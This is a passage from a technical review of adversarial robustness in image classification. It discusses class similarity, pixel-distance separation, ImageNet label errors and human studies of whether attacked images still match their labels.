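| 2 attributes switched | 0.03% | 7.36% | 0.46% |
| 5 attributes switched | 0.60% | 9.53% | 5.31% |
| 7 attributes switched | 2.20% | 10.08% | 14.50% |
| 10 attributes switched | 7.06% | 14.14% | 35.51% |

The noise results separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of their similarity better than Restricted ImageNet can. Doubling the number of classes from 10 to 20 made little difference when the new classes were dissimilar. At the highest noise level, labels changed about 30 times as often when the new classes were similar as when they were dissimilar.

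A ResNet-50 showed the same pattern. The table lists its results at ε = 0.5 and the average number of attributes the noise changed.

| Classes added | Attributes changed | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.09 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 5 dissimilar | 9.83 | 1.03% | 0.53% |
| 10 dissimilar | 6.89 | 0.59% | 0.81% |
| 5 similar | 7.17 | 11.71% | 8.34% |
| 10 similar | 2.42 | 9.91% | 7.37% |

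Adding five similar classes did slightly more harm than adding ten, so the similarity of the added classes seems to have mattered more than their number. The noise also changed fewer attributes in the versions with similar classes than in the matching versions with dissimilar ones. By this measure, larger changes to the pictures don't explain why the versions with similar classes did worse.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that lower similarity between classes generally goes with higher robustness. In the last two rows of the DenseNet table, however, the version with dissimilar classes did worse when seven or more attributes were switched. One possible reason is that the 18 attributes were chosen for the original ten classes and may describe unrelated ones badly. With 27 attributes, switching ten changed 14.24% of labels in the dissimilar version, down from 35.51% with 18. But ten is a smaller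 share of 27 than of 18, so the drop doesn't confirm this explanation. After so many switches, a picture may also no longer show the original object, in which case a new label could be correct.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that concept bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes are similar. The ResNet-50 results support this, but the DenseNet-161 results do not. With ten similar classes and noise of 0.5, the DenseNet bottleneck model changed its label 12.24% of the time, compared with 9.07% for the ordinary network.

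They also used randomized smoothing to prove how much latent noise a network can withstand, and found much smaller differences. At the highest noise level, the average proven radius for DenseNet-161 was 0.742 with the original classes, 0.726 with ten dissimilar classes added and 0.704 with ten similar ones added. These averages leave out pictures that the smoothed network labelled wrongly or declined to label. This probably makes the version with similar classes look better than it was, because only that version had any such pictures.

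The results are also averages over all classes, so they don't show whether the original ten classes became less robust or most of the changed labels belonged to the new classes. Zhang and colleagues say that their tests can't replace pixel attacks. Still, the noise results agree with the five-class experiment by Lee and colleagues, where pixel attacks harmed the classification of cats less when the other classes were vehicles than when they were animals.

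### Clear labels and realistic tasks

The main advantage of a dataset with distinct classes is that nobody can dismiss a changed label as a trivial mistake. Such classes are nearly necessary for testing attacks without a budget, because the test depends on people agreeing about what each image shows.

Datasets without similar classes do not test whether a network can tell similar things apart, which many practical tasks require. A network that always distinguishes birds from bicycles might still be useless for separating edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Bird-or-bicycle also excludes pictures in which the object is small, cropped or partly hidden, although many bicycles appear that way in images from a car's camera. A defence could therefore win the contest and still fail on all such pictures.

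Failure on such an easy task is more informative than success. If small changes to an image can make a network classify a bird as a bicycle, the network will probably also fail when the classes are more similar. A high score doesn't show how well the network would do with more classes or more similar ones.

When attacks can change an image only by a limited amount, reporting a 1,000-class model's superclass accuracy beside its ordinary robust accuracy seems better than building a separate dataset. The photographs and the model would stay the same, so the difference between the scores would show how much of the model's weakness comes from confusing similar classes. The groups would need equal weight, or dogs would again account for most of the result.

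## Whether the classes are distinct: pixel distances and overlapping labels

Restricted ImageNet and bird-or-bicycle leave out similar classes so that the remaining ones are distinct, but "distinct" can mean either that the images are far apart in pixel distance or that people can tell the classes apart. Even the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10 are far apart in pixel distance. To turn any cat image in the dataset into any dog image, an attacker would have to change at least one pixel value by almost seven times the usual budget. But people cannot tell some pairs of ImageNet classes apart.

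### Distances between classes in pixels

Robust training usually lowers clean accuracy. One possible reason is that some classes lie so close together, or overlap so much, that no classifier could be both accurate and robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested this by measuring the distances between images of different classes. They call a dataset r-separated if

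dist(x, x′) ≥ 2r  for any two images x and x′ from different classes

If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, an attacker who can move each image by less than r can never make images from two classes identical. Yang and colleagues measured the distance from every image to the nearest training image with a different label. They used the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest difference between two images in any single pixel value. The table gives the smallest distances on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column divides r, half the smaller distance, by the attack budget.

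| Dataset | Budget ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | r divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

All four datasets are separated at these budgets. According to the paper's caption, the distances are three to seven times the budget, but the ratio for Restricted ImageNet is 36, partly because its budget is so small. At RobustBench's 4/255, r would be 5.7 times the budget.

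These figures leave out a few images. One SVHN picture appears twice in the training set, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, and three photographs in Restricted ImageNet are each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. Including these duplicates would make the smallest distance in both datasets zero. Yang and colleagues also removed two very noisy images from each dataset. One of the two from SVHN was clearly mislabelled.

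### From separation to a robust classifier

Yang and colleagues proved that separated classes always allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Their classifier gives each class i the score

f_i(x) = dist(x, class i) / r

where the distance is to the nearest member of the class, and it chooses the class with the lowest score. A cat image is itself a member of the cat class, so its cat score is 0. Every other class is at least 2r away and scores at least 2. If an attacker moves the image by δ, its distance to any class changes by at most δ, so each score changes by at most δ/r. On CIFAR-10, r is 0.106 and a budget of 8/255 can change a score by at most 0.30. The cat score is then at most 0.30 and every other score at least 1.70, so the answer is still "cat".

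Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness doesn't inherently reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2018 that the loss is unavoidable for certain artificial data, but Yang and colleagues point out that the classes in those data are not separated, because a normal distribution has no upper or lower limit.

But the classifier needs the distance to every image that could belong to a class, and nobody has all of those images. If the training images are used instead, the rule becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the closest training image. The proof then covers a new image only if that image is close enough to a training image of its own class.

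Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns whole distributions, while they measured only the available images. They also checked whether ordinary networks could represent such a classifier by training some with access to the test images. These networks reached robust accuracies of 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. This shows that the networks are flexible enough to represent such a classifier, but a network trained on the test images can memorise them.

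However, a network given standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 without the test images correctly classified about 93% of the training images under ten-step PGD, but only 43.5% of the test images. The separation between classes therefore didn't help much with new images.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to poor generalization and tried to reduce it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With the strongest TRADES setting, dropout narrowed the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images from 42.7 to 26.5 percentage points. Most of this narrowing came from lower robust accuracy on the training images, since robust accuracy on the test images rose only from 48.6% to 52.3%.

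The gap was much smaller on Restricted ImageNet. Standard adversarial training gave about 90% robust accuracy on the training images and 82.3% on the test images. Clean accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 93.5% after ordinary training. The tiny perturbation budget and the large share of dog images probably each explain part of the smaller gap.

### Why separation says little about new images

In an experiment reported in their appendix, Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels and measured the distances again. The experiment shows that separation between classes is only weak evidence about whether a classifier can learn them.

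| Dataset | Smallest distance, real labels | Smallest distance, random labels | Average distance, real labels | Average distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.231 | 0.990 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.479 | 0.476 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.492 | 0.485 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the smallest distances are larger with the real labels. But except on MNIST, the averages barely change, so an image's nearest neighbour from another class is typically about as far away as its nearest neighbour from an arbitrary group of images. Two photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one of their thousands of pixel values, whatever they show.

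CIFAR-10 remains separated even when its labels are random. The smallest distance is 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 between test and training images, both more than twice the perturbation budget of 0.031. The theorem therefore implies that some classifier labels all these images correctly and robustly, but no classifier could predict the random label of a new image better than chance.

Separation in a sample doesn't rule out an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness either. The artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues is an example, with 10,000 weak features of variance 1 and a budget of 0.06. In a sample of 50,000 inputs, any two would almost certainly differ by more than 3, or 50 times the budget, in at least one feature. The sample would look extremely well separated, even though the theorem holds for the distribution it came from.

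### Nearest neighbours in the wrong class

Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarial Feature Alignment* that separation isn't enough, because an image can be far from every other class and even farther from its own. They call a class clustered if no two of its images are more than 2R apart, and a dataset aligned if its classes are separated and clustered, with r larger than R. In an aligned dataset, an image is closer to its own class than to any other, so a nearest-neighbour classifier makes no mistakes.

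None of their five datasets was aligned, and in all of them the largest distance within a class was 1.0, the maximum possible. Alignment is a very strict condition under the ℓ∞ norm, because a class reaches that maximum if one of its images has a black pixel where another has a white one.

Nearest-neighbour accuracy is more informative. The last column of the table gives the approximate accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

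| Dataset | Nearest neighbour, ℓ∞ | Nearest neighbour, ℓ2 | Always the most common class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.92% | 96.92% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.23% | 35.46% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.53% | 17.56% | 1% |
| STL-10 | 11.34% | 28.01% | 10% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 21.15% | not reported | 58% |

(The paper's main table gives the ℓ∞ error rates under the heading "accuracy", but its appendix has the correct figures.)

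A classifier that gives each test image the label of its nearest training image under the ℓ∞ norm is wrong on about 82% of CIFAR-10 test images. On Restricted ImageNet, it does far worse than answering "dog" every time. The construction of Yang and colleagues would give the same poor results if it used the training images in place of the full classes.

The classes in CIFAR-100 are not separated. Park and colleagues report a smallest ℓ2 distance of zero between images of different classes, which means that the same image appears under two labels. They give the smallest ℓ∞ distance as 0.067, but identical images have a distance of zero under every norm, so Park and colleagues may have removed the duplicates before measuring it.

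Park and colleagues' conclusion that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is intrinsic to the pixels doesn't follow from their results. Poor nearest-neighbour accuracy shows that pixel distance is a bad guide to an image's content, but a classifier doesn't have to rely on pixel distance. Ordinary networks classify more than 90% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Distances between a trained network's features predict an image's class much better than pixel distances do. Park and colleagues repeated the nearest-neighbour test on CIFAR-10 using features from the layer just before the class scores. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the nearest neighbour gave the right label for 81.8% of clean images and 47.8% of attacked ones, close to the network's own accuracy of 83.8% and 49.2%. So an attack that fools the network usually also moves the image's features closer to those of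 another class. This is partly to be expected, because the network computes its class scores from those features.

During training, their own defence pulls the features of each attacked image toward those of clean images of the same class and away from those of other classes. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way had a clean accuracy of 91.0% and a robust accuracy of 52.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 80.8% and 40.0% for TRADES. But that TRADES result is unusually weak. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* reports a robust accuracy of 49.5% for TRADES with the same architecture and budget, which would reduce the gain from 12 points to less than 3.

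### Class distance as a guide to training

If class separation guaranteed that robustness doesn't reduce accuracy, a model should be able to train with disturbances of up to half the smallest distance between classes and remain as accurate. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) tested this with random noise rather than attacks in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*. On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance is 0.106, or 27/255. They trained a wide residual network at eight noise levels between 0 and 0.15, with 20 runs at each level.

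Training with noise of 0.106 raised accuracy under noise of that size from 59.3% to 88.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.7% to 86.1%. Clean accuracy was highest with training noise of 0.01, less than a tenth of the supposedly safe level. The gain over training without noise was only 0.25 points and was not statistically significant.

On a simple two-dimensional dataset, by contrast, accuracy was highest with training noise of 0.007, which is more than half the smallest distance between classes (0.004). Siedel and colleagues suggest this is because most points were much farther from the other class than that smallest distance. For CIFAR-10, they suspect that networks have trouble learning to withstand so much noise in images with thousands of values. They saw no sudden change in accuracy at half the smallest distance on either dataset.

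Attacks are harder to withstand than random noise. In 2018 experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 even at a budget of 4/255, far below 27/255.

### How annotators chose ImageNet's labels

A distance between classes means little if the labels are wrong. The three photographs that appear in both the cat and dog classes of Restricted ImageNet may show both animals, since ImageNet's makers only asked workers whether a picture contained one particular class. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) lists duplicates, wrong labels and overlapping class definitions among the dataset's problems.

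In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras and colleagues examined how much ImageNet's labels were affected by the original question put to annotators, which was whether a picture contains a given object. They took 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. For each image, they collected possible labels from the top five predictions of ten models and added the ImageNet label, which gave about 14 labels per image. Annotators first answered the original question for each label separately.

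For nearly 40% of the images, annotators accepted another label at least as often as the ImageNet label. They sometimes accepted as many as ten classes, even for a picture that seemed to show only one object.

Tsipras and colleagues then showed new annotators the most frequently accepted labels together. The annotators had to choose one label for each object and say which object was the main one. If one annotator chose "Scotch terrier" and "soccer ball" and another chose "toy terrier" and "soccer ball", the researchers counted two objects, a dog and a ball. Annotators accepted far fewer labels this way. Much of the earlier confusion therefore came from how the question was asked rather than from the pictures.

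By this count, 2,156 of the 10,000 images contained objects from at least two classes. For 650 of those, most annotators chose a main object that didn't match the ImageNet label. For example, pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, often show a person in military uniform, and annotators tended to choose the uniform. Models still predicted "pickelhaube" for many of these pictures, probably because they had learned which of the two labels ImageNet uses.

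Models were more than 10 percentage points less accurate on images with several objects than on images with one. The difference almost disappeared when Tsipras and colleagues counted the label of any object in the image as correct.

### Classes that people cannot tell apart

Some pairs of classes are hard to separate even when a picture contains only one object. Annotators often accepted both "rifle" and "assault rifle" for images of either class. The class names "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit" overlap, and the instructions for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer" linked to the same Wikipedia page. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) also cites this last pair, and "sunglass" and "sunglasses", as examples of classes that divide "essentially identical groups of images".

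Models did well on some of the pairs that confused annotators, probably because the search engines had returned different pictures for the two names. On other pairs, no model that Tsipras and colleagues tested did much better than chance at choosing between the two labels. They suspect that the searches mixed up the images and that the annotators could not correct this.

### Audits from 2026

Several groups have since relabelled larger parts of ImageNet. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), trained annotators relabelled the validation images of 625 classes. About 40% of the images had more than one correct label, and about 5% contained nothing from any ImageNet class. The annotators saw the top 20 model predictions for each image, which helped them remember the classes but may have influenced their choices.

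*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) introduced ReImageNet, a new set of labels for the validation images, with a box around each object and revised class definitions. Its annotators worked through related classes together, which should help them draw distinctions that the original workers never had to make. According to the paper, earlier corrections disagree with one another, so even careful relabelling has not produced one agreed set of labels.

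*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 11.1% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. This is higher than the 5% above because a label can be wrong even if the picture shows some other ImageNet class. The paper also estimates that 36% to 44% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models tend to get wrong. An image that a model appears to get wrong is thus much more likely than a random image to have a wrong label. This didn't hold for ImageNet-A, another such collection, where wrong labels were no more common than in ImageNet itself.

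### Whether the model or the label is at fault

Images labeled "laptop" and "notebook" in ImageNet can be far apart in pixel distance even though the labels have no clear boundary in meaning. Any two photographs of different computers will differ by much more than 8/255 in some pixel value, so the classes are easily separated in pixel distance. But if the same kinds of pictures appear under both labels, nothing in a new picture shows which label it should have.

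When a dataset has two names for one kind of object, such as "laptop" and "notebook", no classifier can be expected to choose the right label more than half the time. A classifier that gave both labels nearly equal scores would also be very easy to attack, because a tiny change to the image would reverse which label scored higher. The most robust strategy would be to answer "laptop" for both classes, which gives 100% robust accuracy on laptops and 0% on notebooks. The notebook class would then look extremely vulnerable, but only because of the duplicate label.

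When a picture shows several objects, an attack can count as successful even if the new label is just as correct as the old one. In the earlier example from Mopuri and colleagues, an attack changed GoogLeNet's answer from "eggnog" to "mixing bowl", and the picture may well have shown both. This may happen often, because attacks tend to reach high-ranked labels, which can include the labels of other objects in the picture.

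Neither problem justifies a change in a model's answer from "laptop" to "toaster". A change from "laptop" to "notebook" still shows that the answer is unstable, but it isn't evidence that the model has confused two kinds of object. To separate these cases, a tester could merge equivalent classes and accept the label of any object in the picture, as Tsipras and colleagues did for clean images.

Wrong labels alone can't explain most of the errors on RobustBench. The leading ImageNet model fails on about 40% of images under attack. If 11.1% of the labels are wrong and the model fails on all of those images, about 29 percentage points of error remain. Some of the remaining failures may be harmless switches to an equivalent class or to another object in the same picture, but the audits covered only unattacked images, so they don't show how many.

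## How people label the attacked images

Robust accuracy is a fair measure only if an image still shows the same thing after the attack, which is why RobustBench lets attacks make only small changes. Three studies, from 2018, 2023 and 2024, tested how people label attacked images. The 2024 study found that hundreds of CIFAR-10 test images no longer match their labels after attacks within RobustBench's limits.

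### A predicted ceiling near 90% on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked why the best CIFAR-10 models still got almost three in ten attacked images wrong. Perhaps the networks and their training sets were simply too small. To find out, they adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images and fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to the results. One formula gives the loss as

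L = A / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B and E are fitted constants. Doubling the size of the network shrinks the first term by about 15%, and doubling the number of images shrinks the second by about as much. E never shrinks. It is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and training set, and its value is 0.48 if the synthetic images are as good as real ones. A straight line fitted to some of the same training runs converts loss into robust accuracy:

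robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

A loss of 0.48 gives 89.8%, which is the predicted plateau.

This is a long extrapolation. The best network they trained reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, which still puts it at the top of RobustBench. They estimate that matching people would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, close to a billion times as many as training that network took. The plateau also depends on the formula. A second formula that also fitted the results well has an E of 0.52, which the same conversion turns into a plateau of about 87%. The first formula levels off near 84% when it uses the image quality of one of the generators they actually used.

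### Three people and GPT-4

Under AutoAttack, the best network labelled 7,371 of the 10,000 test images correctly and 2,629 incorrectly. It had already mislabelled 632 of those 2,629 without any attack, since its clean accuracy was 93.68%.

Three members of the research team labelled the clean and attacked versions of all 2,629 images. They worked in batches of 100 on a web page at their own convenience, choosing one of the ten classes for each image and marking their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, labelled the attacked versions as a fourth rater.

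On average, a person labelled about 1,675 of the attacked images correctly, or 64%. GPT-4 managed 1,160, or 44%. To get a figure for the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

GPT-4's answers don't enter this figure. The same calculation gives GPT-4 85.31%.

The assumption probably makes the estimate slightly too high. If people mislabelled even 2% of the other images, the estimate would fall to 89%. It also doesn't measure how well people would label images changed specifically to fool them, because AutoAttack computed every change against the network.

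The attack also didn't cause all of the remaining 9.5%. Average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions. People therefore mislabelled 11% of the clean versions if that figure means percentage points, or 15% if it means a relative drop. Such mistakes account for three or four of the 9.5 points.

Bartoldson and colleagues note that the human estimate nearly matches the predicted plateau, and they attribute both to attacked images that no longer fit their label. The match could easily be a coincidence, because the human estimate includes mistakes on clean images and the plateau changes by several points depending on the formula. A network might also pick up traces of the original object that people miss, so human accuracy isn't a strict upper limit for networks.

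### The 727 images that no longer fit their label

Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image invalid if it no longer recognisably shows the labelled class. A rater can guess the right class by luck, so an image can be invalid even if one rater labels it correctly. They therefore counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. GPT-4's correct label could be one of the two, but it could not make an image valid on its own. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not.

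The 727 images are 7.3% of the test set. Elsewhere the paper gives a somewhat higher figure, "roughly 10%", which it takes from the human error rate. The rule could err in both directions. It counts an image as valid if one person confidently sees the labelled cat, even if the other two confidently see a dog. It also doesn't require that people recognised the clean version, so some of the 727 may have been unclear or wrongly labelled from the start.

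Bartoldson and colleagues suggest leaving invalid images out of the benchmark. This raises their own network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. But their network had misclassified all 727 of the removed images, so removing them was bound to raise its score. An attack on another network would alter the same photographs differently and might make a different set invalid. Applying the rule fairly would require new human labels for every model on the leaderboard.

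Invalid images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show only one case, in which the ten-step PGD used for adversarial training turned an image of a horse into something that people might take for a dog. The network was then trained to label it a horse. If this happens often, adversarial training uses wrong labels, perhaps mainly for classes that are easy to turn into one another.

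### Which classes people saw instead

Bartoldson and colleagues call about 39% of the invalid images (roughly 280) deceptive, meaning that most people gave the same wrong label as the network. The rest were ambiguous, with no clearly visible object.

The paper has no table of the classes people saw. It gives the true class and the network's prediction for only 15 sample images, some valid and some invalid. Five of them appear to be the deceptive ones, where most people chose the same wrong class as the network. They saw a cat as a bird, a bird as a deer, a deer as a bird, a horse as a dog and another deer as a dog. All five mistakes were between animals, but only the horse and the second deer were mistaken for an animal of roughly the same shape.

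In 14 of its 15 errors in the whole sample, the network confused one animal with another or one vehicle with another. If the errors had been spread evenly over the wrong classes, about eight would have been of this kind. The remaining error was a bird labelled as an airplane. Only one of the 15 was a cat labelled as a dog. The researchers chose these images as illustrations, so the counts are weak evidence about the other 2,614 images.

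A full table would be useful because animal classes have the lowest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. If most of the 727 invalid images were cats, deer, birds and dogs, the low accuracy of those classes would be partly due to images that no longer show the labeled animal.

### Nine categories at 200 milliseconds

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested 119 people on larger photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a short blank screen. The participant then chose one of nine buttons, one for each group in Restricted ImageNet. The buttons changed position every time.

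The researchers computed the changes with PGD on four versions of ResNet-50. One was trained normally, and the other three were trained adversarially with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Some attacks only pushed the image away from its category. Others pushed it toward a chosen category, and the researchers did this for all eight alternatives with each starting image.

Changes computed on the ordinary network barely affected people's answers. But when the changes were computed on the network trained at a budget of 3, with an attack budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers differed from the original category. In the targeted test, people named the target category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, within the same limit, had no such effect.

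The 60% targeted result is much better evidence than the 90% untargeted result that the attacked images look like another category. Someone who saw nothing recognisable and guessed at random would miss the original category 89% of the time, so the untargeted result doesn't show whether the images look like something else or like nothing. Random guessing could not produce 60% for a chosen target.

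The supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, reports that random changes of size 30 raised the human error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%, so the direction of the change matters and not just its size. The effect also didn't depend on brief viewing. At a budget of 20, people's answers changed about as often when they saw the images for up to 800 milliseconds.

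Adversarial training probably makes the difference because it stops a network from relying on patterns that tiny changes can reverse. To change such a network's answer, an attack has to alter larger features, such as outlines and fur, that people also use. Fooling people still took roughly twice as large a change as fooling a second network trained the same way. Bartoldson and colleagues' images fit this explanation, since AutoAttack computed them on an exceptionally robust network.

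### Whether similar categories were easier to reach

Gaziv and colleagues present confusion matrices to show how precisely they could steer people's answers, but they don't report whether steering worked better between similar classes, such as dog and cat, than between dissimilar ones, such as dog and crab. They have published the anonymised answers and the code for their figures, so anyone could check.

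People named the target class 60% of the time on average, which shows that the target didn't have to be similar to the original class. Each image had eight possible targets. If attacks could reach only the two most similar ones, the average would be at most about 25%. To average 60%, attacks on a typical image must often have been able to reach at least five of the eight. Some of those must have been quite unlike the original, such as an insect or a fish for a picture of a dog. When attacks started from pure noise, which resembles none of the categories, people named the target 70% of the time.

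But a budget of 30 may be too large to show an advantage for similar categories, because it may also let the attack push images well past the boundaries of dissimilar ones. A better test would find the smallest change at which people start to name each target. The untargeted images would also help, because the attack determines which category replaces the original in those images.

None of these studies tested ImageNet's most similar classes. Gaziv and colleagues merged the dog breeds because most people don't know them. Changing one terrier breed into another may take a much smaller perturbation than changing a dog into a bird, so an attacked image could stop matching its exact breed while everyone still sees a dog. Testing this would require people who know the breeds.

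### How large the changes were

For images of this size with pixel values from 0 to 1, RobustBench's ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most about 6.1. Gaziv and colleagues' budget of 30 was about five times larger. The table shows how much each pixel value would change, on the 0–255 scale, if an attack spread each budget evenly.

| Test | Limit | Change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
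| RobustBench, ImageNet | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 4 |
| RobustBench and Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 8 |
| Gaziv and colleagues | ℓ2 30 | about 20 |

An ℓ2 budget doesn't have to be spread evenly across a picture, so Gaziv and colleagues' attacks could change the most important parts by much more than 20.

People may therefore be much harder to fool at RobustBench's ImageNet budget. Gaziv and colleagues report that their most effective network needed a budget of 9, above RobustBench's 6.1, before people named the target more than 10% of the time. The figure is uncertain because they also report scores of 47 and 196 on the same measure for weaker methods, while stating that they searched only budgets up to 30. They also found that targeted changes from ℓ∞-trained networks, the kind in RobustBench's ImageNet track, affected people less than those from ℓ2-trained networks.

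On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the invalid images arose at the leaderboard's own budget, plausibly because a 32 × 32 picture is already blurry and altering a few patches can remove most of what identifies the animal. We therefore can't infer from the CIFAR-10 results how many ImageNet images stop fitting their label at 4/255.

### Cats, spiders and broccoli at 63 milliseconds

It was still unclear whether attacks on networks could affect people at all when Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) ran the experiment in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They used three pairs of ImageNet categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns, and then had to choose between the two categories in the pair.

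The researchers attacked ten ordinary networks at once, because an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool another viewer. They also gave some of the networks a layer that blurred the picture toward its edges, as the eye does. The ℓ∞ limit was 32 on the 0–255 scale, eight times RobustBench's limit for ImageNet, and the changes were visible.

As a control, the researchers turned the same pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the image. The upside-down pattern disturbs the image about as much but no longer lines up with the object. The table shows how many participants were less accurate on attacked images than on clean or control images. Some participants were in more than one group.

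| Pair | Participants | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than on control images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider and snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The paper shows the average size of the effects only in graphs. The difference from the control images was highly significant for cats and dogs and for the vegetables (p < 0.001), but only borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). This would fit the idea that similar categories are easier to confuse, since spiders and snakes look less alike than cats and dogs do. However, the spider and snake group also had the fewest participants, which makes any effect harder to detect.

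In another test, neither answer was correct. For example, a participant might see an airplane that the attack had pushed toward "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the target more often than chance in all three groups, and here the effect was strongest for spiders and snakes. This is consistent with the other result because the original picture belonged to neither category, so the effect depended on how easily people could tell the two possible targets apart. Traces of a dog may look much like those of a cat, whereas a spider's eight legs are harder to confuse with a snake's long body.

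Elsayed and colleagues say that they fooled people without changing the true class, because they chose changes that they thought would not alter what a person with unlimited time would see. Bartoldson and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about their deceptive images, because people gave the wrong answer even without time pressure. It is hard to say that the network made a mistake on these images, unless a photograph's original label still applies after the attack has removed the evidence for it.

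### Small samples and forced choices

In the CIFAR-10 study, three people from the team that had predicted the plateau labelled every image. The main uncertainty is therefore whether other people would see the same things, rather than the number of images. The three knew CIFAR-10 and knew the images had been altered, which might have made them better at finding the original object or more suspicious of what they saw. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images in a public online quiz so that others could add their answers. Gaziv and colleagues had many more participants, but some of their images had answers from only two people.

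All three studies made people pick a class from a list, so a participant could not answer "a dog with a strange pattern on it" or "nothing I recognise". The low-confidence option in the CIFAR-10 study partly addresses this, and targeted attacks help more, because confusion alone shouldn't favour the target class. But when there are only two buttons, as in Elsayed and colleagues' airplane example, choosing "dog" shows that the change to the image influenced the choice, though participants may not have seen a dog.

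Brief viewing is a serious limitation only for the 2018 study, whose images generally no longer fooled people when they had unlimited time to look.

### Newer tests of robust models and people

There seems to be no direct replication of any of the three studies from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent test is a different experiment, described by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They didn't alter photographs. They used an image generator to create pictures on which two robust ImageNet models disagreed, for example because one was confident of a golden retriever and the other of a container ship. For models f and g with target classes A and B, the search minimised

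−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

which is low only if each model gives its own target a high probability.

The researchers made 1,008 such pictures using four models and eight classes, four animals and four vehicles. Sixty people then each labeled 168 pictures, choosing between the two classes with no time limit. Ten people judged each picture.

Each of the four models agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to expose it. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The design explains part of the models' low agreement, because whenever two models disagree and a person has to side with one of them, the two models' average agreement with that person is exactly 50%. The result still shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. Reznik and colleagues calculate that a model that closely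 matched people's choices could have scored more than 85%.

Their results for 17 other RobustBench models don't have this problem, because the search never used those models. On average, the 17 models agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. More robust models did not agree with people noticeably more often.

This need not conflict with Gaziv and colleagues' finding that robust networks can be used to steer what people see, because a network can share some features with people and still separate many classes at different boundaries. Adversarial training controls a network's labels only near the training photographs, and the generated pictures can lie far from any photograph. Reznik and colleagues also cite recent experiments in which images designed with robust networks changed activity in the visual cortex of monkeys, which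 supports the idea of shared features.

The experiment suggests caution about using a robust model instead of human raters to decide which images are invalid. It doesn't show how many attacked photographs stop fitting their label, because its pictures had no original label.
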